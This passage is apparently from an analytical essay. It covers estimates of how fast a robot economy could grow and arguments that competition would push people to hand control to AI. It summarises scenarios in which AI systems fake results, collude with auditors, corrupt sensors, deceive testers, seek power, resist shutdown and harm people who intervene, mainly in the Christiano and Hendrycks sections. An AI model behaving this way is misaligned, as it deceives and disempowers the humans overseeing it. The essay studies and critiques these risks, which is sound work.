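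If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Many plants stand idle for much of the week, so Binder also considered three ways of running them harder. If no machines stood idle during existing shifts, the growth rate would be 0.77. If plants ran shifts around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, it would be 0.85. If every plant ran for all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38, and output would double in six months. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between the last two.

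The result is not specific to the United States. Binder ran a coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

An economy growing this fast would make few consumer goods. Construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

### Robots and computing

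Labour would still cost money, because somebody has to build the robots and the computers that control them. At $30 an hour, a humanoid robot that worked day and night would do about $260,000 worth of work a year. If mass production brought its cost down to $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. An AI server, with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, costs about $425,000. Under Binder's central assumption about how much computing matches a human brain, the server would replace more than a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week.

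These payback times are much shorter than the economy's doubling time because they leave out the factory the robot works in and the materials it works on. They are also based on today's wages, which is reasonable for the first robots but not for the hundred-millionth. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up only 1.4% of output, and data centres take up 0.5%. Including their cost lowers growth under emergency running from 0.85 to 0.79.

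The costs of robot bodies and computing are both uncertain. Binder says humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and estimates of the computing needed to match a brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth under emergency running would be 0.46 per year, and the economy would still double in a year and a half. In Binder's table, a tenfold cost increase cuts growth by about two-fifths, although he writes elsewhere that it would not affect growth significantly.

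### Mining and oil

Growth on this scale would force miners to work poorer deposits. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock. Binder estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne once the economy had doubled, and 3.3 times as much once it had grown tenfold. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. Iron matters more than copper to heavy industry and would hardly become scarcer. Altogether, poorer ores would lower the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02.

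Oil is a bigger problem because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Binder calculates that doubling the world's buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would be impossible with today's methods. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

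The economy would therefore probably have to switch to electricity from other sources. At the costs projected for 2030, growth under emergency running would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, compared with 0.79 on today's energy mix. Four hours of storage would not carry a solar grid through a winter night, so the solar figure is too high. In his summary, however, Binder only doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers growth to 0.70. His summary figures are therefore too high for an economy that runs entirely on clean electricity.

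In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy limits growth more than any other sector. A power source takes about a year to produce as much energy as went into building it. In a version of the model with faster production methods, free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to build its machines and factories.

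### Construction delays

A half-finished factory produces nothing, so waiting slows growth considerably when everything else doubles in ten months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout the project, so on average they wait about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.59.

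Longer delays reduce growth more, but each extra year of delay has a smaller effect, because waiting sacrifices less expansion when growth is slower. Before the mining correction, an average wait of two years for buildings would reduce growth from 0.79 to a little under 0.5.

### Consumption and competition

People would also want to enjoy some of the output. Economists often model this choice with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

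growth = (*r* − *ρ*) / *θ*

Here *r* is the return on investment, in this case the von Neumann rate after the other corrections. The discount rate *ρ* measures how much less people value the future than the present, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Published estimates of *θ* mostly lie between 1 and 2. Binder's results match a *θ* of 1.5 and a *ρ* of 10% a year. That discount rate is high, but he suggests that people might discount heavily if they feared a catastrophe would wipe out their investments.

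The table shows his yearly growth rates as he adds each correction.

| Correction added | Plants run as today | Existing shifts at full capacity | Emergency running | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
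| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time with all corrections | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The table does not combine the most pessimistic assumptions. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants ran as they do today, growth would start at 0.33 a year. The consumption formula would reduce that to about 0.15, a doubling every four and a half years, before the corrections for mining and delays. The fastest-growing large economies today grow about half as fast.

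Binder doubts that people would slow growth for long by choosing to consume more. Ramsey's formula describes one planner who decides for everybody, whereas companies compete for customers and countries compete for power. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. The country that reinvests everything would produce about twice as much as the other after two years, and more than seven times as much after five.

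Binder makes a similar argument about bans. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave up the technology while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production, including of weapons.

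In the country that reinvests half, output and citizens' consumption would both double about every 20 months. It would be under pressure to reinvest more only if falling behind were dangerous, for example because the larger country could threaten it or outbid it for resources. Binder is mainly thinking of military power, and adds that a government with robot factories would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

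### Getting there from today's economy

The rates in the table apply after the economy has shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services to grow that fast. Binder therefore modelled the transition, using 71 sectors to keep the computation manageable, and required that people's consumption never fall below its current level.

He uses energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations require a lot of capital. Machinery and metal production could double within months, since they start small, but energy production would take 2.4 years to double under emergency operation and 4.3 years if plants ran as they do now. With construction delays and a moderate savings rate, the first doubling would take four to five years even under emergency operation, and the second would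 take a little over two more years. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Workers might do well at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. This would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factories while the boom lasted. His forecast fits Trammell's point that human labour keeps its value as long as robots are scarce.

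A small group of enthusiasts could start the boom while everyone else held back, provided that nobody stopped them. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in self-expanding factories, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, would double the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% would double it in about twelve.

Binder argues that people would not soon run out of things to buy, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Consumers could therefore absorb the first three doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on what else the owners of the machines wanted, such as new kinds of products, weapons or more factories.

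### Faster production methods

The production methods of 2017 suit human workers at human wages. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster growth could be with methods that suit robots. Robots need no offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these and matching the fastest construction times on record would give a growth rate of 0.88 a year after accounting for delays. The rate would reach about 1.3 to 1.4 if plants also closed part of their gap with the best-run ones, used more labour and fewer machines, and bought cheaper, less durable equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of that economy for nearly all its life.

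Binder also looked at older production methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, which could become an advantage if cheap robots replaced the human workers. The von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machinery. When Binder let his model choose among methods from 1947 to 2017 and combined them with most of the other improvements, growth rose to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. His central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

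These higher figures are less reliable than the original one because they depend on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, which aren't based on measurements. Binder also didn't recalculate the effect of depleting oil and ores. He is most confident about removing offices and other facilities for people, which seems right, since an unstaffed factory wouldn't need them.

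### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder assumes that technology does not improve. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is rougher than his work but covers a longer period. They expect an industrial explosion to have three stages: human labour under AI direction, factories with no human workers, and very small machines that can build almost anything.

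Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before manual work. People would then do physical jobs under AI direction, perhaps wearing phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI watch and advise them. This resembles the society with earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold at this stage. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

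The factor for management looks high. Davidson and Hadshar get it by comparing top firms with the average, but not all of that gap comes from better management. Binder finds that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant with the same inputs, and he attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things that AI could improve.

At the next stage, AI-controlled machines do all the physical work and can make more of themselves. A network of factories would do this together, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than each robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its physical capital. That implies a doubling in two years, and better AI management might shorten it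 to one year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about a year. They trust the second method less. Both results agree with Binder's, but Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

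Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In other industries, costs typically halve after output has doubled a few times, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. For the last stage, they use living things as a guide to how fast small machines could reproduce. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks.

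They extend the cost trend over a billionfold increase in robot production to check whether robots could get that fast before filling the Earth. The result ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending on the trend. A range that wide suggests the method is of little use for so large an extrapolation. They also acknowledge that a single kind of equipment that did not get cheaper could hold back everything else.

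Their figure for available energy is more useful, because it bears on premise 5. They suppose machines could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so energy use could grow about 500-fold, which is only nine doublings, before reaching that level. At Binder's rates, an industry that kept growing would compete for a noticeable share of the planet's sunlight within 10 to 30 years of reaching full speed.

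### How many robots could factories build by 2030?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, study the years before robots build robots. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run production, and ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They begin with output in 2025:

| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
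|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the trend for humanoids, because it starts from almost nothing and most customers buy them for research or publicity. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use last year, according to the Latvian news report *Robotu armija aug* (Jauns.lv). The number of industrial robots in the world's factories took seven years to double.

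Denain and Rivière use wars to estimate how much a sudden demand for robots could speed up production. In the Second World War, the yearly growth factor of US fighter plane production rose from 1.25 to 2.8, and that of tank production from 2.57 to 4.47. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the growth factor for world production of small piloted drones rose from 1.11 to 1.32. They conclude that a comparable shock would multiply the yearly growth factor for robots by 1.4 to 2.2, so that output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months. A robot boom would lack wartime governments' power to order car factories to make tanks, but robots that could replace manual workers would probably attract far more money than any war industry did.

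Factories and gearboxes would limit the start of such a boom. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a US car plant can take as little as six months. Each humanoid robot also needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Current world output of two of the main types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Manufacturers could expand production, since making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking.

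If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible. They think anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. Binder estimates that a robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so humanoids could not replace most of them for years after the breakthrough.

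### Drexler's alternative to humanoid robots

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks it is wrong to picture humanoids building humanoids. In *Toward deep automation*, he points out that one robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022, more than three times what Binder assumes for a whole robot. Mass production relies on chains of simple machines that each perform a single motion. If making a product takes 1,000 motions, a chain of 1,000 single-motion devices can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots moving at the same speed. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

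Drexler argues that the bottleneck is designing all these special machines, and that AI could take over the design. Computer-controlled tools could then make the parts with little labour. Assembling a unique machine would still require eyes, hands and improvisation, but he considers automating that work relatively unimportant because it is needed only to set up a new production line.

Drexler's argument does not lower Binder's growth estimate. Like Drexler, Binder thinks humanoids are an inefficient way to automate work, and he uses them only because their cost is easy to estimate. His 2017 tables already include the specialised machinery of existing factories. Drexler's view that one-off assembly is rare fits a steady economy better than one that doubles every year. In the fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, so people or machines would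 constantly be setting up new production lines. Drexler suggests that at such a scale it would be worthwhile to mass-produce the machines used for mass production too. Factory sites would still differ, so capable general-purpose robots would be valuable there.

### Chips

Chip factories may be harder to multiply than robots. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* discusses the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes about 65 of them a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and it depends on specialised suppliers that have limits of their own. The paper argues that these limits would remain even if AGI sped up the engineering work 100-fold or more, at least until capable robots were also available.

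*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Patel's website, gives a reason to expect faster expansion. It estimates that in 2025 the chip designer Nvidia would earn about $200 billion from chips that used up only about $6 billion worth of the factories of its manufacturer, TSMC. Chip buyers could therefore pay for many more factories, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The estimate does not show how quickly ASML's suppliers could grow.

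When a reader raised the problem, Binder was sceptical that chips would hold back growth, because they are a small part of the capital needed by the economy he modelled and a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a weakness of the method, because in a table of 398 sectors, a product that only one company can make looks as easy to expand as the rest of its sector.

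### The assumption of full automation

Binder's economy needs machines that can do all the work in mining, energy, manufacturing and construction, but not jobs such as law or babysitting. Binder argues that a few tasks machines still couldn't do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

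This works only if the workers can learn the remaining task and move to where it is done. A million former accountants would not relieve a shortage of people who know how to run a chip factory, and few would move to Chile to do the last job in Lee's mine. As long as such tasks remained, premise 2 would be false.

Binder also gives a reason to expect robots soon after AGI. An AI that could do every remote job would need a mechanical engineer's spatial reasoning and an animator's sense of movement, and those skills would also let it control a machine. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, handling radioactive material and later performing surgery. Binder therefore concludes that robots have been limited more by their controllers than by their hardware, though Lee disagrees about the hardware.

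These calculations assume premises 1 and 2 and work out how fast the economy could then grow, so they are not evidence that full automation will happen. Binder says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that machines will not take over all the work, and he allows that they may be right. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a one-year doubling time as a forecast.

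## Arguments that competition forces people to hand over decisions

An economy that doubled every year could still make what people wanted, as long as people decided what it made. Several researchers argue for premise 3, that people would not keep deciding for long because firms and countries that let machines decide would overtake the rest. In most versions of the argument, this can happen without anyone wanting it, because each manager or minister hands over a few more decisions for a sensible reason, such as matching a rival's lower prices.

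### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that many companies or states have powerful AI and none of them dominates. The first version runs as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff for them.
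2. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The others automate more and more of their management, in some cases up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. Between them they supply materials, land, construction, power and robots that can build almost anything, so they can operate without the rest of the economy. Critch calls this network the production web.
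4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms give up ordinary money because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used to audit.
5. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that customers have suffered. Board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content.
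6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and supply the basics of life. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans depend on.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate along with everyone else. Governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance.

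Critch concludes that it matters little who takes which step, because the pressure to produce more pushes in the same direction regardless. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can walk in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. He therefore thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and people would also have to make the competition less intense.

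The versions end the same way because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate his claim but aren't evidence for it. The fastest version is also hard to believe, because its factories take six hours to assemble and each starts five more a day, whereas the economies in Binder's calculations take months to double.

It is harder to explain why the firms would stop paying their shareholders. A company can automate everything, trade at full speed and still hand its profits to people, who could spend them on food. If food became scarce, its price would rise, and even a company seeking only profit would have a reason to grow more. In Critch's story, the software's real objectives are opaque networks of numbers that developers tuned for productive business, which only roughly match what the owners want. The story therefore depends on imperfect alignment as well as competition.

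Competition could explain why owners would put up with the imperfection. Suppose one company's board meets every week to correct its management software, while a rival's board meets once a year. The first company is better supervised but slower, so its directors may decide to skip a few meetings. They would prefer that all boards met weekly, but they have no way to arrange it.

### Christiano's two stories

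In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one way people would lose track of what the machines were doing, a subject Critch says little about. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to win someone's vote for a candidate by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it cannot learn that way to help the person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote, because people can't quickly measure whether the help was good.

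People therefore give AI systems goals they can measure, such as profit for a company or fewer complaints for a police force. At first these goals are close enough to what people want, and people correct the mismatches they notice. As the systems improve, they find unintended ways to meet the goals. The police hide their failures and suppress complaints, and companies manipulate customers and regulators. Investors still own their shares, but their advisers trick them into thinking that their money is changing the world. Eventually correcting the goals becomes too complicated for people, so they give that job to machines as well.

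In this story, competition matters most when somebody tries to stop. Christiano expects that some states might slow down, and that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He also thinks most people might never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong, because many of them would be getting richer for a while.

The essay also describes a more sudden failure. Training tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI system that sought influence for its own sake would score well, because useful work is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might only teach it to look good. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. If they were common, a war or a natural disaster might set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. In this scenario, the systems' own goals cause the harm, and competition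 matters less.

Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), begins with AI systems that run factories, warehouses and construction sites and design the robots inside them. Soon people cannot tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results. Shareholders receive dividends, customers like the products, and cities survive in war games.

Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. People fix each problem by penalising the AI for the frauds they discover and adding more cameras, satellites and auditors. This works for years, but each addition makes the system harder to understand, and machines build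 and maintain more and more of it.

People could still shut everything down at this stage, but no country wants to do it alone. American officials have good forecasts of what would happen to the United States if it stopped and China did not. Eventually the machines break the sensors too fast for anyone to detect, and they replace the records with ones that always show good news. Humans who try to intervene are stopped or killed.

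In the story, competing AI systems fail to expose one another before that point because people cannot tell which auditors to believe. People train some suspicious auditors, which always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way that a person would understand, and others that always report that everything is fine. The story depends most on this step. If even one auditor could explain a real plot clearly, people would have a warning and a reason to stop together.

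Christiano writes that, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder in the story, society handles AI better, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He guesses that the change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one would take 3 to 30 years, and sets the story near the fast end. A much slower change would scare him significantly less, because people would have time to solve the problems. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he similarly describes the most likely danger as a world where very few humans understand the domains that matter most.

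### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, looks for a general law behind such stories. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin that are sufficient for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention, or inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
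- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies use different systems for different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers buy more of whatever works best. Web browsers already evolve this way. Chrome spread because users liked its features, and Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same underlying code as Chrome.

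Hendrycks then argues that the AI agents that spread fastest would be those that deceive people, seek power and avoid being switched off, whatever their designers intended. In his example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will generally do better. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a mistake they stop checking to save money. They give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

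The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the argument a mathematical form. From one generation to the next, the average value of a trait *z* changes by

Δ*z̄* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*·Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

Here *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and *w̄* is its average. The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(*w*·Δ*z*), measures how copies differ from their originals.

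In a made-up example, 1% of AI agents are willing to break the law, and firms copy them 10% more often than the others because they earn more. If copies are exact, their share rises to about 1.1% after one generation, half after about 48, and 99% after about 96. In nature, that many generations can take centuries, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could pass through many generations in minutes once they were designing their successors.

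Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads an AI system at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. These definitions make the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a combine harvester would also count as selfish. Hendrycks's argument leads to catastrophe only if AI systems also actively deceive people and resist control.

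### Wild or domesticated?

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics offer so many. The complaint is fair, because small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If inspectors found and deleted 15% of the law-breaking agents in every generation, those agents would leave 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as many copies as the others, and they would slowly die out.

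In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main published reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related objection. They argue that Lewontin's conditions also hold when a breeder decides which animals reproduce. Wild animals tend to be selfish because selfish ones leave more offspring, but dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks needs only the broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will evolve, but he bases his prediction that it will be selfish on how wild animals behave.

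For now, people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, and they can retrain a copy so that it behaves differently from the original. They can therefore influence both terms of the Price equation, selection and transmission. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which makes the evolution of AI even less like that of animals.

An intelligent AI might pretend to be tame so that people would copy it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. They accept that deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way. They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument would apply, and the danger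 would be grave, if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money.

The comparison with dogs corrects Hendrycks on biology, but much of his economic argument still holds. The breeders of AI are companies, and a company may profit from an agent that breaks the law without getting caught. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. If companies judge their systems by measurable results, as in Christiano's stories, they may breed systems that are good at producing those measurements. Whether selection favours obedient AI therefore depends on what companies pay for and what they can check.

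In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revive the evolutionary warning. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete".

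Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest, and he published a shorter version in the same journal. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to prepare for the scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is closer. Both sides agree that people should not let AI systems control their own copying.

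### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably satisfied, even if its leaders care nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

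They point out that US consumers buy about 70% of the country's output. A shop can reliably offer coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have earned the money to buy it. If AI did the work, people would lose their bargaining power as employees, and without wages they would also lose much of their influence as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives to hand decisions to AI. One is competitive pressure, which Critch also describes. A firm that closely supervises its AI decides more slowly than one that doesn't. Another is scale, because a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. A third is gaps in the law. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but few comparable rules or costs apply to AI.

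The last incentive is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in human skills they expect machines to replace. If students expect software to take over translation, fewer of them will study languages. Firms that struggle to find translators will then buy the software, perhaps before it is as good as a person. The expectation can therefore partly fulfil itself even if people overestimated the technology.

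These changes would reinforce one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies enriched by AI could spend money to influence politicians and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on those companies would also have less reason to listen to voters. The authors say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

The weakest step in the argument is from needing people less to obeying them less. Strikes do lose their force if nobody needs the strikers, but the step is less convincing for elections, since pensioners do not work and governments still try hard not to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work. They note that past governments have seized property and revoked rights, but that even the worst of them relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet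 basic needs. A fully automated state would not depend on people in this way, though it might still have courts and elections. The four incentives also differ in strength. A parliament could close the gap in the law by taxing machine labour as it taxes human labour, but it could not make people as easy to copy as software.

### Five shared assumptions

Critch, Christiano, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues all rely on most or all of the following assumptions:

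- *Delegation pays.* A firm earns more if it lets AI systems decide. Until AI reaches what Cotra calls supremacy in management, keeping some people involved is still profitable.
- *Oversight is costly.* Checking takes time and money, and the cost is large enough to affect who wins.
- *Rivals cannot agree to hold back.* Each of them might prefer that everyone kept people in charge, but none can rely on the others.
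- *Winners reinvest their gains.* A firm or country that earns more uses the extra money to grow, rather than giving it to shareholders or citizens to spend.
- *Early steps are hard to reverse.* The people who used to do the work leave or forget how, and essential services come to depend on the machines. Hendrycks adds that an AI system might deliberately make itself hard to remove from a power grid or a bank.

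### Two firms with different amounts of oversight

In a made-up example, two firms start out the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 20% a year. The other pays people to check those decisions and grows by 15%. After 20 years, the unsupervised firm is 1.20²⁰ ≈ 38 times its original size and the supervised firm is 1.15²⁰ ≈ 16 times, so the unsupervised firm is about 2.3 times as large as its rival. The table shows how this ratio changes under other assumptions.

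| What happens | Yearly growth, unsupervised firm | Yearly growth, supervised firm | Size ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight costs 5 points of growth | 20% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Oversight costs 1 point | 20% | 19% | 1.2 |
| The unsupervised firm makes two serious errors and each time pays damages worth 40% of its size | 20%, apart from the damages | 15% | 0.8 |
| A regulator requires the same oversight of both | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
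| The unsupervised firm pays a quarter of its profits to shareholders | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| The supervised firm drops its oversight after 10 years | 20% | 15%, then 20% | 1.5 |

The effect nearly disappears if oversight slows a firm's growth by only one percentage point a year. The unsupervised firm then ends up just 18% larger, a gap that a popular product or a bad manager could easily outweigh. Research that makes AI systems easier to check would therefore weaken the argument, even without any agreement among competitors.

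Liability works if courts can trace the damage to the firm and the firm can pay. In the example, two payments of about 35% of the firm's size would cancel its advantage, if human checking would have prevented both errors. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times its value.

A rule that applies to both firms makes them equal again, but each ends up less than half as large as it would have been without oversight. A national rule also has the same weakness that Binder sees in a national ban on robots, because a foreign firm that grew by 20% a year would be 2.3 times as large as either of them.

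In the last row of the table, the careful firm gives up its restraint. It stops losing ground but never regains what it has lost. Waiting is therefore risky for a firm that expects to give up eventually, because every year of restraint leaves it permanently smaller. If it expects its rival to accept oversight later, then by the same calculation it has a reason to hold out, but only as long as it can survive the loss.

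### How much restraint can competitors afford?

The supervised firm survives in all of these cases. Even in the first, it grows sixteenfold, though its share of the two firms' combined size falls from 50% to 30%. If the same thing happened to every organisation that kept people in charge, the result would be relative disempowerment. A firm would go out of business only if it lost something essential, such as its investors, its customers or scarce materials that its rival could outbid it for.

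Whether a company can afford human oversight of its AI systems depends heavily on its profit margin. If oversight costs 5 cents per dollar of sales, it bankrupts a company that makes 3 cents of profit per dollar, but takes only a sixth of the profit of a company that makes 30. Large firms with few competitors can therefore afford oversight more easily than small firms in crowded markets, though they might not choose it, since their shareholders might prefer the extra profit.

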